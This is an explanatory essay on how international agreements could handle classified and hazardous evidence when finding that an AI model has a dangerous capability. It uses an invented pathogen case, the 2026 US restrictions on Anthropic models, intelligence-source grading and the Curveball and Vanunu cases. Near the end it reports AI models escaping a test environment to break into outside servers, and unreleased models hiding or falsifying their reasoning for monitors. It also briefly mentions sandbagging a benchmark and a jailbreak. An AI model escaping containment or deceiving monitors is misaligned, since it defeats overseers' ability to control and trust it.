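# Classified and hazardous evidence in international findings of AI capability

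## What is an international finding of AI capability, and why would its evidence be secret?

An international finding of AI capability would be an official conclusion, reached under an agreement between states, that an AI model can do a specified dangerous thing. The idea comes from proposals for treaties under which governments would stop the training of the most advanced models once such a danger appears. No such treaty exists. If one did, some of the evidence for a finding would be unsafe to publish, and states would have to accept a costly halt to training based partly on evidence that their companies and citizens could not see.

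The most advanced AI models are called frontier models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best across many tasks. Developers train such a model by having computers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output improves. This takes an enormous amount of calculation, called compute and measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

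Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, and the Board notes that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Developers therefore test their models. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. It may be anything from a set of exam questions to a long trial in which volunteers attempt a task with the model's help. A capability finding is the official conclusion based on such tests and any other available evidence. The trigger is the condition in an agreement that obliges the parties to act once a finding establishes that it has been met. Here, the required action is a halt, which means stopping the training of frontier models temporarily or indefinitely.

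### An invented case

Suppose a group of states has signed an agreement that requires every party to stop frontier training on its territory after a finding that a model gives people without laboratory training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. In this example, the model is M, its developer's home country is State A, and a rival country is State B.

An engineer on the developer's safety team runs an internal test in which M's advice gets her past a mistake that usually stops beginners. Her managers shelve the result. She writes a memo, attaches the transcript and sends both to the agreement's technical body through a confidential channel. Some weeks later, State B tells the same body that two of the managers have discussed the test in writing and were alarmed by it. State B's intelligence service has read their messages, but State B does not say how.

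The technical body demands access to M, and State A makes the developer grant it. The evaluators begin with written questions on biology. M does very well, but this does little to show that it could help a novice make a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests a randomised controlled trial as the sort of test that would be persuasive, and the evaluators run one. They divide volunteers at random into two groups, give one group M and the other a search engine, and set both to work on a harmless organism that requires similar techniques. The group with M succeeds far more often. Because testing with a dangerous organism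 would be unsafe, specialists instead read the transcripts and judge that the help would carry over to one.

The body writes up its finding, a council of the member states adopts it, and the obligation to halt takes effect. Governments order their developers to stop frontier training, and inspectors visit data centres to check. The orders apply equally to M's developer and to companies in a dozen countries that had nothing to do with M. Most of those countries have seen only a two-page summary.

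### Who would decide

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the judgement to AI safety institutes, the public testing bodies set up by the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and others. Their conditional treaty sets a compute threshold above which the institutes examine each model during development. Training continues unless the institutes judge the model's risk unacceptable, in which case the states must make sure that its development pauses. Some of the evidence would be secret because the deeper tests need access to the weights, and the review cites a recommendation that only public testers with security clearances should carry them out. An institute may also get that access only to models from its own country. State A's institute would then test M, and everyone else would have to recognise the result without repeating the work.

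A panel of independent experts is another candidate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers one for the opposite decision, when to relax a limit already in force. Finke expects friction because a state may weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently from the experts, and then see their decision as a loss of sovereignty. A panel with the power to start a halt would surely face the same complaint even sooner.

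There is also disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals the same review covers, want developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, though they concede that no developer can yet fully do so. Their rule would ease the secrecy problem considerably, because developers would need to present evidence they already hold.

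All this is still only proposed. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) were still calling for urgent legal efforts between states in September 2026. The same month, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were struggling to agree on a response after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, urged companies to slow down. The US government's June 2026 restrictions on AI models were a national measure, and dialogue between the United States and China has not produced a halt agreement. Researchers are borrowing from older regimes instead. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as possible models for AI.

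### The 2025 halt proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival, published a full draft of a halt agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, with commentary on each.

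Their halt begins when the agreement enters into force, without requiring a finding, and restricts training runs according to how much compute they use. The parties ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

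Capability is addressed indirectly, through the monitoring of permitted runs. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the coalition's technical body may order that run, or a whole class of runs, to pause until it deems them safe. Such an order is in effect a capability finding, but the article gives no test for what counts as worrisome. The technical body sits under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and either may veto the body's decisions. A pause order against an American or Chinese model could therefore survive only if the country it hurt most did not veto it.

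The coalition would depend heavily on spies, interviews and informants for its information. Each party watches the others with its own intelligence services and may pass what it learns to a division of the technical body. No party has a duty to spy, but Scher and colleagues think fear of superintelligence is motive enough. American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on subjects that the agreement now restricts. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which is a reasonable safeguard but could also deter the researcher from saying anything against that state. Whistleblowers get more protection, since the draft voids non-disclosure agreements that would silence them, forbids retaliation against them and their families, and offers asylum and anonymous channels. According to the commentary, the nuclear safeguards system contains no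 explicit protection of this sort. Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, if the whole Executive Council agrees.

The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but also to hide whistleblowers' identities except where disclosure is strictly necessary. It does not explain how the body can follow both rules when a whistleblower is reporting on one of those two governments. A third country's intelligence service would have a different worry, because anything it gave the technical body would also go to the United States and China.

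### Why a capability trigger needs more secrets

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Compute is also easier to observe than capability. It requires chips, buildings and electricity, and about 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Publishing the size of a training run also doesn't help anyone make a poison. But there is little agreement on where to set a compute threshold, and those proposed for treaties range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread.

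Compute limits still require some trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot reliably learn what computations another state is running, and that rules on computation in data centres cannot be verified today, though five years of serious effort could change that. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise finds that such checks need significant research progress. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development.

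Capability is much harder to establish. Two data centres can look alike from orbit and draw the same power while only one of them is training a model that could help make a pathogen. The people who know the difference are the developer's staff, anyone who has spied on them, and testers with access to the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three problems for outside testers: they must be sure that they have the right model and not a weaker stand-in, the test must be secure for both sides, and it must measure what it is meant to measure. Methods for meeting the last requirement are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can shift a model's score significantly. An evaluator with a doubtful score will want to know what the engineers saw, which informants and intercepted messages can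 reveal.

Scher and colleagues make a serious argument against waiting for a capability trigger. They want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of it as well as further training. A compute limit would still require evidence of capability, though. By an estimate they cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so a fixed limit becomes outdated. Their draft therefore has the technical body test permitted models to see whether the thresholds need to change. The body may give the parties a summary of the results, but it shares details only if its head thinks that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

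### Four reasons for secrecy

Closed evidence is evidence that the deciding body sees but the affected party or the public does not. The file on M contains a lot of it, for reasons that have little in common.

State B's report on the managers' messages says only that two people were worried about a test, which is harmless in itself. State B needs to hide how it found out, because State A would close the gap within days. This is known as protecting sources and methods. The report can be rewritten to remove any sign of how State B got the information, or it can be treated as a lead and the point proved some other way. The IAEA took the second approach when it called for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

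The transcript of M's advice is hazardous evidence, meaning that its content would help someone cause harm no matter who produced it. Hiding its origin would not reduce the danger. The technical body can publish how often each group of volunteers succeeded and restrict the instructions to a few specialists. Since 1946, US law has similarly restricted nuclear weapons data from the moment they are created, even in private hands, until an official body releases them.

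The engineer herself needs protection, because she may lose her career, and her liberty too if State A regards her memo as treason. Anonymity and asylum both help. If she reaches safety and agrees to speak, her account can become public evidence, with the dangerous details left out. The transcript would remain unfit to publish whatever her circumstances.

Evidence may also be secret because it is commercially valuable. The developer's training code and data would be worth a great deal to a competitor. The harm from a leak would be mostly financial, so compensation can repair it, and on-site inspection can often prevent it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials may read training code and data on site, a log records who has looked at what, and inspectors may not carry storage devices out of the building. M's weights are hazardous as well as valuable, because a thief could strip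 out the safety filters and use the model.

A single document can raise all four problems. The engineer's memo quotes the transcript, including the instructions, and describes an unpublished technique the developer uses to get the best performance out of M. Only five people saw the test, so any quotation could help identify her. If State B's service had copied an early draft of the memo from the company's server, publishing that draft would reveal the intrusion. A redaction that fixes one problem can leave the others, so the engineer could still be exposed after an editor deletes the instructions.

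### Accuracy, containment and acceptance

A body that handles such a file wants to reach an accurate finding, keep the secrets contained and have its decision accepted by the states that must obey it. These aims conflict. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would show a state is complying may also make that state feel less secure. Finke describes a similar difficulty in setting conditions for relaxing a limit. The conditions that best capture the real risk tend to be the hardest to verify unambiguously, and even a clear condition may leave the parties without evidence they all trust. Finke would put accuracy first, national sovereignty second and verifiability third.

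In the case of M, the technical body could show the transcripts to fifty biologists from twenty countries. They would probably catch mistakes, and their governments would find the result easier to believe, but any of the fifty could leak a recipe. If only five specialists read the transcripts, a leak is less likely, but nobody else could tell if those five were wrong about the step from the harmless organism to the dangerous one. Acceptance can also conflict with accuracy, since a council of states may reject a sound finding because a halt is expensive, or adopt a weak one because it hurts a rival.

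How much acceptance matters depends on what else makes states comply with the agreement. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips and that states comply mainly because violations damage their reputations. A government that can truthfully say it never saw the evidence loses less reputation if it starts training again.

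## What happened when the US government restricted AI models on evidence it did not publish?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market worldwide without publishing the evidence for its decision. No treaty or international body was involved, but this is the closest real parallel to the case of model M.

### A secret threshold

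The government was already testing frontier models by then. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Section 3(a), agencies must develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", meaning secret tests of how well a model can do things like break into computers. The process also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models have crossed it. Agencies may share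 the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order contains no other definition of a covered frontier model, so a developer cannot tell from the text whether its model is one and has to ask. Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen to get it early. Agencies had 60 days to set up the framework. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

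On paper, the order creates a secret threshold and lets one official make the capability finding, but the finding does not require anyone to act. The Commerce Department soon showed that it could restrict a model without such a finding.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by the American non-profit in a lawsuit described below, states that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

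Export controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad. Applying them to AI models and their use was unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the public could read the letter's wording only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

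Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China. He did not identify any such use of the two models, and he applied the restrictions to foreigners of every nationality.

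The Harvard Law Review essay also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user gets answers but never sees the weights. Commerce might reply that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. That defence is hard to judge because Lutnick had not identified the danger he was trying to prevent. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

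### What the evidence was thought to be

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which this technique revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It found that other public models could also identify them without a jailbreak. It also said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

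The rebuttal is detailed, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, but if the government relied on other evidence, the rebuttal did not address it.

The public heard the government's reasons mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Axios also reported that an official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The administration later said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

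These explanations would need different evidence. If the problem was a faulty safeguard, officials would have to show that the jailbreak made Fable produce something dangerous that people could not easily get elsewhere. If the government needed time to protect itself, the evidence would concern weaknesses in its own networks, which no government would publish. Anthropic's point about minor, known vulnerabilities is a fairly good answer to the first explanation but has little bearing on the second.

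Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Many people in computer security objected. In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, executives and technical leaders from the United States and allied countries asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the directive. They also wanted a commitment to an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks. They accepted that models like Mythos are good at finding flaws in software.

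### How the controls ended

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, which Axios obtained, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and its foreign employees could use it. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick wrote, without giving details, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. According to Protect Democracy, the government has not published the names on the list or the criteria for choosing them.

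On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Outsiders could not tell why. Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak, agencies may have finished protecting their networks, or the evidence may have been as weak as Anthropic thought.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also held up, though without a public directive. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that it was still waiting for government approval on 29 June. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI had privately agreed to distribute its most advanced models only to partners vetted by the government. OpenAI complained that the reviews were not sustainable. Within a month of an order that disclaimed licensing, two leading developers had needed official permission to sell their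 best models.

### The framework nobody outside may read

Officials also told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. An official defended the silence by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Staff went through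 the document with large technology companies the next day. Some of its contents leaked, including an exemption for open models reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's court filings (2026). The group sued on 1 September and asked for an injunction to speed up the response. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right joined the call for publication that month, Semafor reported. Signatories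 of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the free-market R Street Institute.

In September the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came on 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index:

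| Records | Main reasons for withholding them |
| --- | --- |
| The framework, seven pages, dated 31 July | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages, dated 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved partners, 46 pages, June to September | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; confidential business information |

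The national security exemption applies to information that the government has properly classified. The official said in August that the framework was unclassified, so the exemption is hard to justify unless somebody classified the framework later. Privilege is also a weaker reason for secrecy than any of the four in M's case. It protects advice and debate inside government, but by October officials had been treating the framework as finished for three months. The draft order is included because the government cited it as the record showing the scheme's legal authority. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

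### Was the secrecy justified?

Some of the secrecy was probably justified. A test of hacking ability may well contain realistic attacks, and anyone who obtained it could learn from them. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service might learn something from the threshold about what the NSA believes American networks can withstand. Critics of the framework concede much of this. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Protect Democracy likewise left the classified benchmarks and thresholds out of its request.

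The June directive can be defended in a similar way. If officials feared that people would use Fable to attack federal networks, it would have been reasonable to act first and explain afterwards. A full explanation would have told attackers about the jailbreak and the weak networks before anyone had fixed either, and a week's notice would have given them a week to exploit both. But this defense justifies only a delay, because a short account of the jailbreak and the remedy should have been much safer to publish once the controls ended on 30 June.

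It is also a poor reason for telling Anthropic so little, because the company had built the model, had already seen the jailbreak demonstrated and was better placed than anyone to fix it. Officials could have shown the sensitive part to a few Anthropic employees with security clearances, even if it concerned federal networks and could not be sent to a company with foreign staff.

Secrecy about the framework's ordinary rules is the hardest part to defend. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of it cannot find out why. The large developers have read the rules, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this benefits established firms. The White House's supporters have replied that the document is still evolving,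 which might excuse withholding a draft, but the 28 messages show that agencies were already using the framework to approve customers.

Protect Democracy also points to how much OpenAI disclosed about a serious incident. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis based on roughly 1,300 transcripts. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was describing an attack that was over, but it suggests that people can explain a dangerous cyber capability in some detail without giving others that capability.

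The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic before June, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the directive came from concern about safety or from a wish to crush a company the government disliked. In August a federal judge called other government actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That ruling does not prove that the June evidence was bad, and the delay to GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against a grudge, since OpenAI faced restrictions too. But people had good reason not to take the government's word, and publishing some evidence was the obvious way to reassure them.

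### How far the comparison goes

The United States acted alone, against a company under its jurisdiction, and could threaten it with criminal penalties. The fact that Anthropic complied that evening is therefore weak evidence about whether a country would comply with an international body.

The directive also applied to the use of finished models and, unlike a halt, did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Lutnick could undo his decision with a letter, and did so in 18 days. A council of states might take much longer to reverse a mistaken finding, so an error based on closed evidence could do more harm.

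Nobody is known to have made a formal capability finding in June. Agencies had 60 days to build the benchmark, and the directive came ten days into that period. Transformer criticised the directive for resting on no formal test or agreed threshold. The government acted on a suspicion before it had settled how to test it. A treaty body with an established test might do better, although an urgent tip could put it under the same pressure to act early.

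The restrictions affected countries that had no part in the decision. Allies lost access to models they had been using for cyber defence, and the White House then planned to show its framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before Fable launched. If the framework rules out such access, even close allies will be unable to check an American finding by testing the model.

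## How much weight can intelligence and insider testimony bear when the source is hidden?

In the case of model M, the technical body starts with two pieces of testimony, the engineer's memo and State B's report on the managers' messages. Neither proves that M can help a beginner make a pathogen, but both should affect the body's judgment. Intelligence agencies have long had methods for deciding how much weight to give such testimony, and have sometimes made serious mistakes when using them.

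### How analysts grade a report

NATO forces grade raw intelligence with a two-character code that British naval intelligence devised in the Second World War. The letter gives the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it. The number gives the information's credibility, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can assess it. An improbable story from a usually reliable informant would get B5.

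The engineer would get an F because she has never reported anything before. State B's report would also get an F, since the technical body doesn't know whether it came from a hacked server or a bribed colleague. State B's own analysts may have given their source an A, but the body has no way to check that. Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, but they mostly pick matching pairs such as B2 or C3, which suggests that they judge a story by its source's reputation.

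American intelligence analysts work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. When they describe a source, they can cover its access, validation, motivation, possible bias and expertise. Access means being in a position to know, and the engineer has excellent access to one test. Validation means somebody has checked that the source has this access. Motive matters because the engineer may hold a grudge, and State B may want a rival's best model switched off. Analysts also look for corroboration, which is worth much less if the second source got the story from the first.

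Analysts then state how sure they are, in terms that are easy to misread. Under ODNI's rules, likelihood is the chance that a claim is true, and the top band of the scale, "nearly certain", means 95 to 99%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. "High confidence" therefore means that the analyst thinks the evidence is solid, not that the claim is proven or has a particular probability.

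Intelligence agencies have never fully agreed on what confidence levels mean. The National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence officers, found in about 2019 that most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but applied different criteria. All put the quality of the sources first, while some also weighed the number of assumptions or the potential for deception. The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons used such terms without explaining them, and its high-confidence judgment that Iraq possessed biological weapons was wrong.

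### How far a report should move belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose the technical body initially sees a 10% chance that M gives beginners substantial help, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 8 to 9, or 47%. A second report of the same quality from an independent source multiplies the odds by eight again, to 64 to 9, or 88%. But if the second report merely repeats the first source, it would have followed the first whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and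 the probability stays at 47%.

When sources are hidden, the body may not know whether two reports come from two people or one. Suppose a source would speak up 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, and there is a 50% chance that both reports come from the same person. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (0.9 divided by 0.55), which raises belief from 47% to 59%. Finding out that the two sources were independent, without learning who they were, would add almost thirty more percentage points.

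A state with an interest in the outcome may make a claim whether or not it is true. If State B's developers are behind, State B might want everyone to stop. If there is a 90% chance that it would accuse M if the claim were true and a 30% chance if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 3, and its accusation raises belief in the claim from 10% to just 25%. A state whose own companies are ahead has more to lose from a halt. If its chance of accusing M were also 90% if the claim were true but only 5% if it were false, the ratio would be 18 and belief would rise from 10% to 67%.

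A delegate's final estimate also depends heavily on their initial one. The report that raises a sceptic's estimate from 10% to 47% would raise an initial estimate of 70% to 95%. Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, but delegates who write down their guesses can at least see whether they disagree about the source or started from different beliefs.

### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The fullest official account is the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out why American intelligence on Iraq had been wrong.

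The Germans questioned Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans interview him, saying that he would refuse to talk to Americans and spoke no English. *CURVEBALL Background*, by the DIA's director (Jacoby, 2005), described an agency that passed on questions and published the answers. The DIA's human intelligence branch told the Commission that it was just a "conduit" and that checking the source was the analysts' job. But analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically plausible, which it was. Nobody on the American side established that Curveball had worked where he said he had.

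One American met Curveball before the war, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA. The official came in May 2000 to check whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, because he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident. The result was inconclusive. The official also noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover.

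More warnings followed. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used. The images should have made analysts less confident in his account, but they kept their confidence by suggesting that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

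The 2002 estimate attributed its account of the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three had links to an Iraqi exile group. The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another recanted in October 2003. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible", which apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible.

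Officials also assumed someone else had better evidence. In autumn 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny saying so. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he expected other sources to support the case. According to the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, the Germans refused to certify Curveball's information or let the CIA see the original transcripts. The doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used Curveball's claims at the UN in February 2003.

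Even what Curveball had claimed is disputed. Jacoby wrote that Curveball presented himself as a project manager who had helped design the mobile plants. Five German intelligence officials said they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The Germans had their own reputation to protect by then. The transcripts would have helped settle this, but the Americans did not have them.

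Investigators found that simple facts contradicted the story. Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident in 1998. When CIA officers finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency concluded that he had made everything up, and suspected that he had done it to get permanent asylum.

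### Vanunu

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, truthfully told the Sunday Times that Israel was secretly making nuclear weapons there. The newspaper had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so it had good reason to be careful. Vanunu brought around 60 photographs he had taken inside the plant. Reporters looked into his background, and specialists including Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear physicist, questioned him in detail about the production process.

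The Sunday Times published Mordechai Vanunu's account of Israel's nuclear weapons program in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Experts could examine Vanunu and his photographs directly, whereas American analysts had only summaries of what Curveball said. But Vanunu was most reliable on what he had seen and handled himself, and he had seen a production line, not the finished arsenal. The newspaper's experts used his production figures to estimate that Israel had between 100 and 200 weapons, while estimates today are closer to 90.

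### What an AI insider can know

The engineer in the M case is in a similar position. She can report what she typed, how M answered and what her managers did with the result. But she cannot tell from one session whether M would help most beginners, whether a search engine would have helped as much, or whether a colleague has since trained the ability out of the model. No employee knows the upper limit of what a model can do, because results depend so much on the prompt.

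*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 what more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had told Axios. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

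Readers cannot tell how many of the two dozen people ran the tests and how many heard about the results from the same colleagues. Some of their statements are also easier to check than others. Someone with access to the logs could check whether a model hid its reasoning, but "too unsafe to release" is a judgement that does not specify a model or task.

Part of the story has outside support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so there is little doubt that the hidden models are much stronger in mathematics, but this is weak evidence that they can help with pathogens. Anthropic's own disclosure in August was more modest, describing an unreleased "Model 2" as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks but a smaller jump than the previous one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model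 2"* (2026). The anonymous sources may have meant a different model, since Anthropic trains many exploratory versions. An investigator would have to ask each source which model they had used, and when.

Some insiders have given their names. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI on social media in September of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that another insider said on the record that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Named witnesses risk more by lying, and investigators can check what jobs they held. Their motives are harder to judge. Many employees own shares that would lose value in a halt, which makes their warnings more believable, but a rumour that a company's secret model is frighteningly powerful can also be good advertising.

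### Legal protection and retaliation

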